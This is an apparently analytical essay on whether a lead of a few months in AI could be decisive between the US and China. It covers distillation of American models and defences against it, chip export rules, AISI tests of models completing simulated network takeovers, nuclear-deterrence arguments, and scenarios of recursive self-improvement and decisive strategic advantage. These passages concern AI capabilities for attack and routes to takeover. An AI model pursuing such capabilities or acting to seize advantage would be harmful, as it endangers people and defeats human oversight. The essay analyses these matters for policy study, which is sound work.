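On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of the previous level, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is the company's own estimate, and it could leave out extraction that Anthropic no longer detects.

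A US Commerce Department rule on rented chips followed on 19 November. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

A week later, a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, described the first signs of delay. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but hadn't done so. A person familiar with the matter blamed defences against distillation for part of the delay and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, in which case Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.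 Tom's Hardware cites The Information as reporting that DeepSeek faces the same problem with distillation, and Bloomberg as reporting that Asian data centres now have spare capacity.

These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and a laboratory running late has a reason to blame Washington. GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway, because it has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it was to follow. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match models of GLM-5.5's size.

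Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came just as close to the frontier. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind on the day of each release and falls another day behind every day until the next one. Its average lag would be eight months if it released a model every six months, and 11 months if it released one every 12. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese laboratories release models in between.

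### Copying or computing power?

Defences against distillation and curbs on renting chips overseas create a natural experiment, because they affect some laboratories more than others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two measures to act at different times, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses SI (superintelligence) as its term for AI. Defences against distillation should slow intermediate releases soon, because they affect post-training. Losing rented chips should mainly affect pretraining, the large training runs that give a new flagship its basic abilities.

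The laboratories also differ in how much they would lose without overseas data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more heavily than others do. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that ByteDance trains abroad too, while DeepSeek can train at home on chips it stockpiled before the export bans.

| Developer | Dependence on rented chips abroad | Do the US agencies accuse it of distillation? |
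|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High | Yes |
| Alibaba | High | Yes |
| Zhipu | Some | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Low | Yes |
| ByteDance | Substantial | No |

The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek and ByteDance. If copying has kept the Chinese lag short, DeepSeek should fall further behind while ByteDance roughly keeps its position. If rented computing power has mattered more, ByteDance should lose more ground than DeepSeek. If neither loses ground, their own skill and the chips they still have must matter more than either side in the dispute suggests.

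The comparison will be imperfect because ByteDance may have distilled American models without the agencies accusing it, and because DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, which could slow it for unrelated reasons. Moonshot is already adapting by distilling models from Google and Meta, according to The Business Times, and by looking for chips to rent in Europe. The lag could also grow because American laboratories speed up, so analysts should check how fast the Chinese models are improving.

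GLM-5.5's delay is only slight early evidence that copying matters, because Reuters reported the delay when the rule on rented chips was just a week old. The effect on pretraining will take longer to appear. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually leave China less exposed to such restrictions.

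### Building on the leader's newest model

A follower can also use the leader's model to help with its own research. Suppose the leader builds one model, uses it to build a better one, and uses that to build a third, paying for every step. If the third goes on sale, a fast follower can buy access to it and start work on a fourth without having paid to develop the first three. The follower could catch up with the leader, or even pull ahead, after spending far less.

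Copying may already go beyond training on a model's answers. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal training systems and to research model architecture and reinforcement learning.

The argument is stronger about cost than about who ends up ahead. The leader had the third model before its customers did, so it can start on the fourth earlier, usually with more chips. The follower overtakes only if the leader pauses or the follower does the next step better. But the money the leader spent on earlier generations gives it little protection.

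The leader could respond by keeping its best models for its own researchers and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit how much outsiders use a model, which would help if AI research takes a great deal of computing power. Both options work only if nobody steals the weights. American laboratories already hold back their best models to some extent, if Lambert is right that their internal models are far better than Zhipu's and Moonshot's. He thinks they have been able to delay releases so far because demand for their released models is still enormous.

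Complete secrecy would be expensive. Anthropic acknowledges in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* that even blocking distillers has meant turning away significant revenue. Revenue helps pay for chips, so a leader that withholds its models may eventually have less compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a leader that ended up with a third less effective compute would lose nearly two months of its lead. Withholding its models would lengthen the lead only if it set the follower back by more than that.

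### Has more compute bought a durable lead?

Abiri argues that American advantages in resources haven't produced a lasting lead in capability. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and its private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead in Arena's rankings shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

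These numbers overstate how much China caught up, because gaps in scores shrink near the top of any test. A tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of only about ten months, so a short lead doesn't show that compute no longer matters.

Abiri also points to falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 by 2022. But falling costs help the leader too, so copying is a better explanation for a narrowing gap. His main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, which he says matched o1 with a model that cost $6 million to train, when American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He concedes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. The US agencies' claim about distilled data, if true, weakens the example further.

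He is also sceptical of export controls, partly because Chinese companies got around them by using cloud services. The November rule targets that workaround. If Moonshot's releases slow to one a year, the controls will have had more effect than he expected.

Abiri is right that a lead in any particular capability tends to be short. A leader can still stay six months ahead indefinitely by developing new capabilities as rivals copy the old ones, if it keeps its advantage in compute and copying takes time. A government that relaxes safety rules to keep a dangerous capability from its rival therefore delays the rival by only a few months, even if its own laboratories always stay ahead.

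## When could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Delaying a rival by a few months would matter a great deal if the leader could use those months to do something the rival couldn't undo. Most advances in AI offer no such opportunity. A model that makes programmers 10 percent faster helps its owner a little, and the rival gets the same help half a year later. Some capabilities, though, have a threshold effect, meaning that improvement changes very little until the capability passes a certain level and then changes a great deal. Nuclear weapons are an example, because a country with nine-tenths of the material for its first bomb can't build it yet.

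Passing a threshold first isn't enough. The leader also needs time to put the new capability into service and time to use it, while the rival keeps catching up. A lead can therefore be decisive only if:

lead time > time to deploy the capability + time to use it to lasting effect

An effect is lasting if the rival can't reverse it after reaching the same level. The lead time starts when the leader passes the threshold and ends when the rival passes it too, or finds another way to block the effect. This lag is forward-looking, so the backward-looking estimates of four to eight months are only a rough guide. Even a long enough lead may not be decisive, because the leader may choose not to act, or the rival may be able to retaliate by other means.

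### Fixing software and building bombers

A six-month lead could give the leader time to get serious software flaws fixed before its rival can find them. Its newest model might find flaws that no earlier model could in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies use. If the leader took a month to get the model to the companies that maintain the software, and they took three months to fix the flaws and get customers to install the fixes, the work would be finished two months before the rival had an equally good model. If the fixes took six months instead of three, the rival would have its model a month before the work was finished.

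If the leader's model designed a much better bomber, the leader would still have to build a factory to produce it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a contributor to a detailed forecast of very fast AI progress, describes one of the quickest cases on record. In the Second World War, the US government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later the plant was turning out a bomber an hour. At that pace, a rival six months behind would have an equally good design two and a half years before the leader's factory reached full speed. The leader would gain half a year of extra production, which could matter in a war already under way but wouldn't bring domination.

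The forecast supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make such a conversion in one year instead of three. The essay's author doubts this, and even one year would be twice as long as the lead.

### Comparing the lead with the speed of the transition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about short leads in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other lead large enough for complete world domination. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), whether one project gains such an advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI advances from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

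If that transition takes three months, a leader six months ahead finishes before its rival starts. If it takes ten years at a steady pace, the same rival has covered 95 percent of the distance when the leader finishes. But the pace may not be steady. If most of the improvement comes in the last month, a rival only one month behind still has most of it to make when the leader finishes.

Bostrom compared the length of the transition with leads in past races to build bombs and spacecraft, where the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. The first Soviet atomic bomb came 49 months after the American one. With either lead, the leading project could complete a transition of a few weeks before its rival began, but not one lasting decades. If the transition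 took about a year, the leader might or might not finish first.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objects in the same post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. The objection is weaker for a large state. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined. It would still have to use its AI throughout its economy before others did the same.

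In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that even gradual progress could give one side such an advantage. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the argument "made a big mistake".

In the essay series Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improves fast enough. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.

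His first number doesn't support the second claim by itself. A century in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of six months would equal only five years of military technology. To gain 20 to 30 years in six months, the leader would need progress at 40 to 60 times the normal pace. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them before the war, whereas an AI lead would at first provide only designs. A lead of months would be enough only if the leader could use some capability, such as hacking, almost as soon as it was developed. Aschenbrenner does suggest that superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces.

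### What four years of nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only state with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Despite this four-year lead, the United States didn't dominate the world. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It dropped the first one on Japan three weeks after the first test, but declassified figures put the stockpile at only 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post doubts that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, even if American bombers had got through, because it had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The Harmon report, a US military review from May 1949, found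 that bombing 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but wouldn't by itself force a surrender.

American restraint also played a part. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching an attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. Bostrom thinks conquest by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable moral and human harm. He expects a state to be more tempted to use its lead if a future technology lets it disarm the others without killing anyone, so American behaviour in the 1940s is weak evidence about how a state would use such a technology.

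The technology set a third limit. Atomic bombs could destroy cities, but they couldn't occupy a country or find hidden laboratories, and owning them didn't make it much easier to invent the next weapon. AI might make that easier, because it can help with research.

The small stockpile is probably the best explanation for the first three years, when the United States could not have won a quick war even if it had wanted to. For the last year, it is hard to tell how much was due to restraint and how much to the limits of the bomb. The United States needed about three years of its four-year lead to build even 50 bombs, so a country with a six-month lead would have lost it long before reaching that number.

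### A simulated attack, completed in April and again in July

Cyberattack is currently the most plausible example of a threshold, because a state can deploy software in days and an intruder either takes over a network or doesn't. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model must complete all 32 steps to take over the network.

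AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). That version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it, according to The Decoder.

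AISI and its American counterpart CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and reported in July that the model had completed "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

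The first two rows show the threshold effect. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but it completed the whole attack fairly often, which Opus 4.6 never did in the tests.

China's lag was 100 days when measured by first success, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to that of Kimi K3, but it was longer when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 did only slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. It hadn't yet reached Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, so China's lag in reliability was still growing when the institutes tested Kimi K3. But China was improving quickly, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, had averaged only 11 steps.

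Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well. Two models with the same 20 percent chance of success could easily score 1 of 10 and 3 of 10. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 1 of 10 and 7 of 10. The averages and the results on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws, also show a gap in the same direction. On ExploitBench, the most capable models achieved the most serious outcome on about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

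Which lag matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, a model with a 10 percent success rate needs 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, while a model with a 65 percent rate needs three. A state with plenty of chips could then make up for an unreliable model by running it more often. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, extra attempts don't help and the unreliable model remains far behind.

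Neither model's success amounts to a decisive advantage. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Both assessments conclude only that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone has already given them access. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI add that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about war, because companies restrict how customers use their models and a government at war wouldn't restrict itself in the same way.

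Anthropic has tried to use its lead much as in the software example above. When it announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most important software. The defenders had 100 days before a Chinese model first completed the same simulation, and somewhat longer before one could do so reliably. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so the defenders were running out of time against anyone who could run the model, not just one rival state.

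### When an early lead feeds itself

A lead could also become decisive gradually, if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this for two economies that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that can do any work a human can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early gains keep widening the gap until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

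The model follows the gap between the two economies in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Left alone, each gap tends to close as ideas spread and the follower invests. But better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. When hardware isn't scarce and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, the gaps grow if:

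*βρ* > *ab*

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves quality, *ρ* is how strongly quality encourages wider use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the quality and usage gaps would close on their own. If both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the leader pulls away.

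A leader can pull away slowly. With those last numbers, and equal starting gaps in quality and use, both gaps double about every seven years on the model's logarithmic scale, so a 13 percent lead would grow to 28 percent in that time.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely, so its lead grows more slowly at first. But it can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the poorer follower can't afford to keep up.

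Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In each one, the leader had an advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The advantage then faded, and the feedbacks determined what happened next.

| Length of initial advantage | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
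| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

The ranges cover slow and fast investment. A longer initial lead hardly changes whether the gap grows, but makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. In this model, a lead of a few months can be decisive if the feedbacks are strong, but even two years isn't enough if they are weak.

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs, so they aren't probabilities of real outcomes. AI improvement fed on itself in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and his range for that feedback produces it in five-eighths of all runs. Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for AGI, so he drew both from the whole range between 0 and 1. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it. An initial advantage measures how long the leader grows faster, which isn't quite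 the same as how far behind the follower is.

Even in the runs with self-improving AI, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which gives the follower time to respond. Sytsma tested a response in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Intervening earlier usually worked better. A government that believed this model would therefore have a reason to act while the gap was small, which is an example of the commitment problem.

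### Nuclear weapons that survive an attack

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI can't give any state complete dominance while its rivals keep this capability. They make this argument in a *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. In a summary of the interview, Rodriguez says they consider AI's effect on nuclear deterrence more important than any boost to the economy or conventional forces.

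Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage from superintelligence would overcome even this defence. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a strike as successful only if the attacker disables all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

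That threshold is very hard to meet. Aschenbrenner cites Israel and its allies intercepting 99 percent of about 300 Iranian missiles as an example of superior defence. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 percent that got through would have caused about three explosions. A leading state that attacked its rival also couldn't test the whole plan beforehand.

Most of his proposed methods also fail the condition for a short lead, because they require manufacturing and deploying sensors, drones and interceptors. Only an attack on the computers that control the weapons could plausibly be carried out within a few months, and outsiders can't judge how vulnerable those computers are. As long as the computers are secure, second-strike forces are the strongest reason to doubt that a lead of a few months could bring military domination. They offer less protection against the economic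 dominance in Sytsma's model, because a threat of nuclear retaliation wouldn't be credible against a country that had simply become much richer.

Even a lead that isn't decisive could be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A follower that wrongly believed its missiles had become vulnerable might automate its response, which would raise the risk of accidental war.

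### How long adoption takes

Inventing a technology first may matter less than spreading it through an economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases this argument on past industrial revolutions. In his account, the countries that gained most from technologies such as electricity were those with enough trained engineers to use them in many industries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and some uses need careful safety testing.

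Even if AI spread as quickly as smartphones, a lead of a few months would look small. Sytsma bases his adoption rates partly on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. At that average pace, a country six months behind would trail by about 5 percentage points in adoption. Its economy would be slightly less productive, and the difference would shrink as both countries approached full adoption.

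This objection applies to uses that depend on many people and firms changing their habits. It applies much less to an intelligence agency that runs one model on its own computers, or to a laboratory that uses AI to speed up its own research.

### Enough chips to use the lead

The time a state needs to use a capability depends partly on how many copies of the model it can run. If the work can be divided among copies, then:

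time to use = amount of work ÷ number of chips

Suppose a task, such as checking all of a country's important software for flaws, would keep 1.2 million chips busy for one month. A state that can spare 600,000 chips would finish in two months and need another month for deployment, so a six-month lead would be enough. A state that can spare only 100,000 chips would need a year for the task and 13 months in all. If it reached the threshold six months before its rival, it would still have seven months to go when the rival got there. A rival with 600,000 chips would then finish four months before the state that started first.

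A state that is months ahead may get little use from its lead if it has fewer chips than its rival, while a state with many chips can exploit even a short lead. When two rivals have nearly equal inputs, a lead of a few months is most likely to be decisive if the task needs only a small share of either side's chips and no new factories. The leader must also be able to finish the task before the rival notices and responds.

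## What happens to a short lead if AI speeds up AI research?

A six-month lead is worth more when AI is improving quickly, because the leader gets further in six months. If AI systems do the research that makes AI better, progress could keep accelerating, and a short lead could turn into a very large advantage. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

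If both sides' capability grows at the same constant exponential rate, a lead of a given number of months always corresponds to the same capability ratio. Suppose capability doubles every four months on a scale where ratios are meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. A leader six months ahead is then one and a half doublings ahead, or about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as capable as the follower.

The effect of a speed-up on this factor depends on when the follower speeds up too. If both sides double their pace on the same day, the factor stays at 2.8 and the lag shrinks to three months. But if the extra speed comes from having a good enough AI researcher, the follower gets it only when its own models reach that level, six months later. The lag then stays at six months, but that period now contains three doublings, so the leader ends up eight times as capable as the follower.

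### A toy model of runaway growth

The leader's advantage grows without limit if every improvement in AI speeds up the next one. A toy model can show how. It is an invented illustration with no data behind it:

d*A*/d*t* = *C*·*A*²

*A* is capability and *C* is the compute used for research, which stays fixed. In ordinary exponential growth, capability improves at a rate proportional to *A*. The model has a second factor of *A* because AI does the research, so AI that is twice as capable also does it twice as fast.

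Dividing both sides by *A*² shows that 1/*A* falls by *C* every month, in a straight line. On some date it would reach zero and *A* would be infinite. If the leader has τ months left before that date, its capability is 1/(*C*τ). A follower with the same compute, on the same curve but *L* months behind, has τ + *L* months left, and its capability is 1/(*C*(τ + *L*)). Dividing one by the other gives:

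leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = (τ + *L*)/τ

With a constant six-month lag, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower when it has 24 months left, twice as capable when it has six, and seven times as capable when it has one. The ratio rises from 2 to 7 in five months. Large, fast shifts of this kind lead to war in Powell's model, although a ratio of capabilities is not a probability of winning.

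No real process can grow to infinity, and chips, electricity, data or the limits of the task will slow growth at some point. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, rules out even faster-than-exponential growth in machine intelligence. The model doesn't show where growth slows, which matters a great deal to the follower. If the curve flattens, a follower on the same curve reaches the same plateau six months after the leader, and the ratio goes back to about one.

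### What six months is worth in chips

The same toy model also converts a lead in months into a ratio of compute. For the follower to arrive at the same time as the leader, its 1/*A* has to fall from *C*(τ + *L*) to zero in τ months. The follower therefore needs (τ + *L*)/τ times the leader's compute from now on, which equals the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

| Months the leader has left | Leader's capability relative to the follower's | Compute the follower needs, relative to the leader's | Compute needed if research speed grows only with its square root |
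|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 49 |

The model's exponent of 2 is arbitrary, but any exponent above 1 gives the same figures in the third column. Those figures do assume that twice the compute makes research twice as fast. The last column shows how much more compute a month takes if extra compute helps less than that.

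A leader six months ahead has done six more months of research. A follower with twice the compute makes up one month of research every month, so it draws level after six months. With one and a half times the compute it needs a year, and with 10 percent more it needs five years. In general the follower needs *L*/(*k* − 1) months, where *L* is the lead in months and *k* is the follower's compute divided by the leader's. This holds under both steady and self-accelerating growth, as long as the speed of research is proportional to compute. Under self-accelerating growth, however, the follower must also catch up before the leader's progress becomes too fast to match, so a follower that needs six months will fail if that happens in three.

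The two invented followers from the start show how much this can change. State A has as many chips as the leader and is six months behind. State B has a third of the chips but is only two months behind, because it copies what the leader releases. Suppose the leader has 12 months of work left and stops releasing its models. A arrives after 18 months. B has 14 months of work left at the leader's pace, but it can no longer copy and works at a third of that pace, so it needs 42 months and arrives two years after A, even though it is closer to the leader today.

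### Could software alone run away?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress could accelerate like this without new chips. They imagine AI systems that can do everything a remote researcher at a leading AI company does. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean that software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means every ingredient of AI except hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

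They argue that soon after such systems exist, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster than it is today. Whether it then kept accelerating would, they argue, depend on two opposing effects. Better software makes the automated researchers better or cheaper to run, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

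The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. With returns of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, and with returns of 0.8, each takes about 19 percent longer.

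Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. For example, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition programs at constant accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the returns above 1. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

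The weak point is their measure of research effort, which counts people but leaves out the computing power for experiments, which also grew greatly each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes that compute in research effort. On its rough figures, effort and efficiency both triple every year, so the returns are 1. Both growth rates are so uncertain that the true value could easily be above or below 1.

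Eth and Davidson point out that, if they are right, a count of chips would soon be out of date as a measure of the leading developers. The leader's software would improve so fast that its existing chips could do many times more. The number of chips would still affect how quickly a follower later went through the same process.

### Would a year's lead stay a year?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a six-month lead would then equal five years of normal progress, or a 243-fold advantage in efficiency, compared with 1.7-fold today.

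*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several coauthors published in 2025, applies this premise to a race between the United States and China. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarizes the shared premise as AI transforming the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. In the scenario, China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and steals a leading American model, but is still about two months behind when American research is running at full speed. In the toy model, a two-month lead means an 8 percent advantage in capability when the leader has two years left, and a factor of three when it has one month left. This explains why characters in the scenario treat two months as very little time but possibly decisive. Although the scenario gives specific numbers, it is fiction and isn't evidence that any of this will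 happen.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in the essay on soft takeoff, that a short lead could be decisive even if AI never improved suddenly. A country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably dominate them. If AI made innovation ten to a hundred times faster, 30 years of progress would take between three years and about four months, and leads of that length are common. The leading project could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything others published or leaked.

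Critics replied that secrecy costs a company too much, because it gives up sales revenue that could buy more compute and research. The company would have to depend on investors, and in an economy growing that fast, people who were rich a year ago would soon be relatively poor. Another objection was that a company 30 years ahead would lack the factories and army that a country with the same lead would have to use the technology.

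Kokotajlo conceded part of this objection but answered that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on one secret project. This version of the argument is the relevant one for rival states, and it met less resistance. A critic who doubted that a company could pull ahead agreed that a major power might do so and easily win a war, in less and less time as growth sped up.

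The essay's most doubtful assumption, which Kokotajlo himself later criticised, is that today's leads would keep their length in calendar time. If everyone's research became ten times faster on the same day, a one-year lead would shrink to about five weeks and would represent the same amount of progress as before. The lead would stay a year long only if the follower got the speed-up a year later. So the argument works only if the speed-up comes from AI that the leader has and the follower doesn't, and the leader keeps that AI to itself.

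### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

Evidence from inside the laboratories improved greatly in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude does at least large chunks of more than 90 percent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude leads rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to rate AI's work.

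The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

METR gave a newer and more independent estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, but the true figure could be anywhere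 from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions an objection from some sceptics that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its capabilities. These claims can both be true, because the extra spending could go to experiments and to running AI researchers, which don't count as training compute in the narrow sense.

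There are good reasons to treat the doubling with care:

- It covers well-specified tasks that a program can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's own warning that messier tasks may not have sped up as much.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
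- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the causes would hand others "a roadmap" for going faster.

METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about risk. In November METR was equally sceptical of informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

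The acceleration also shows up mainly in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without automated research.

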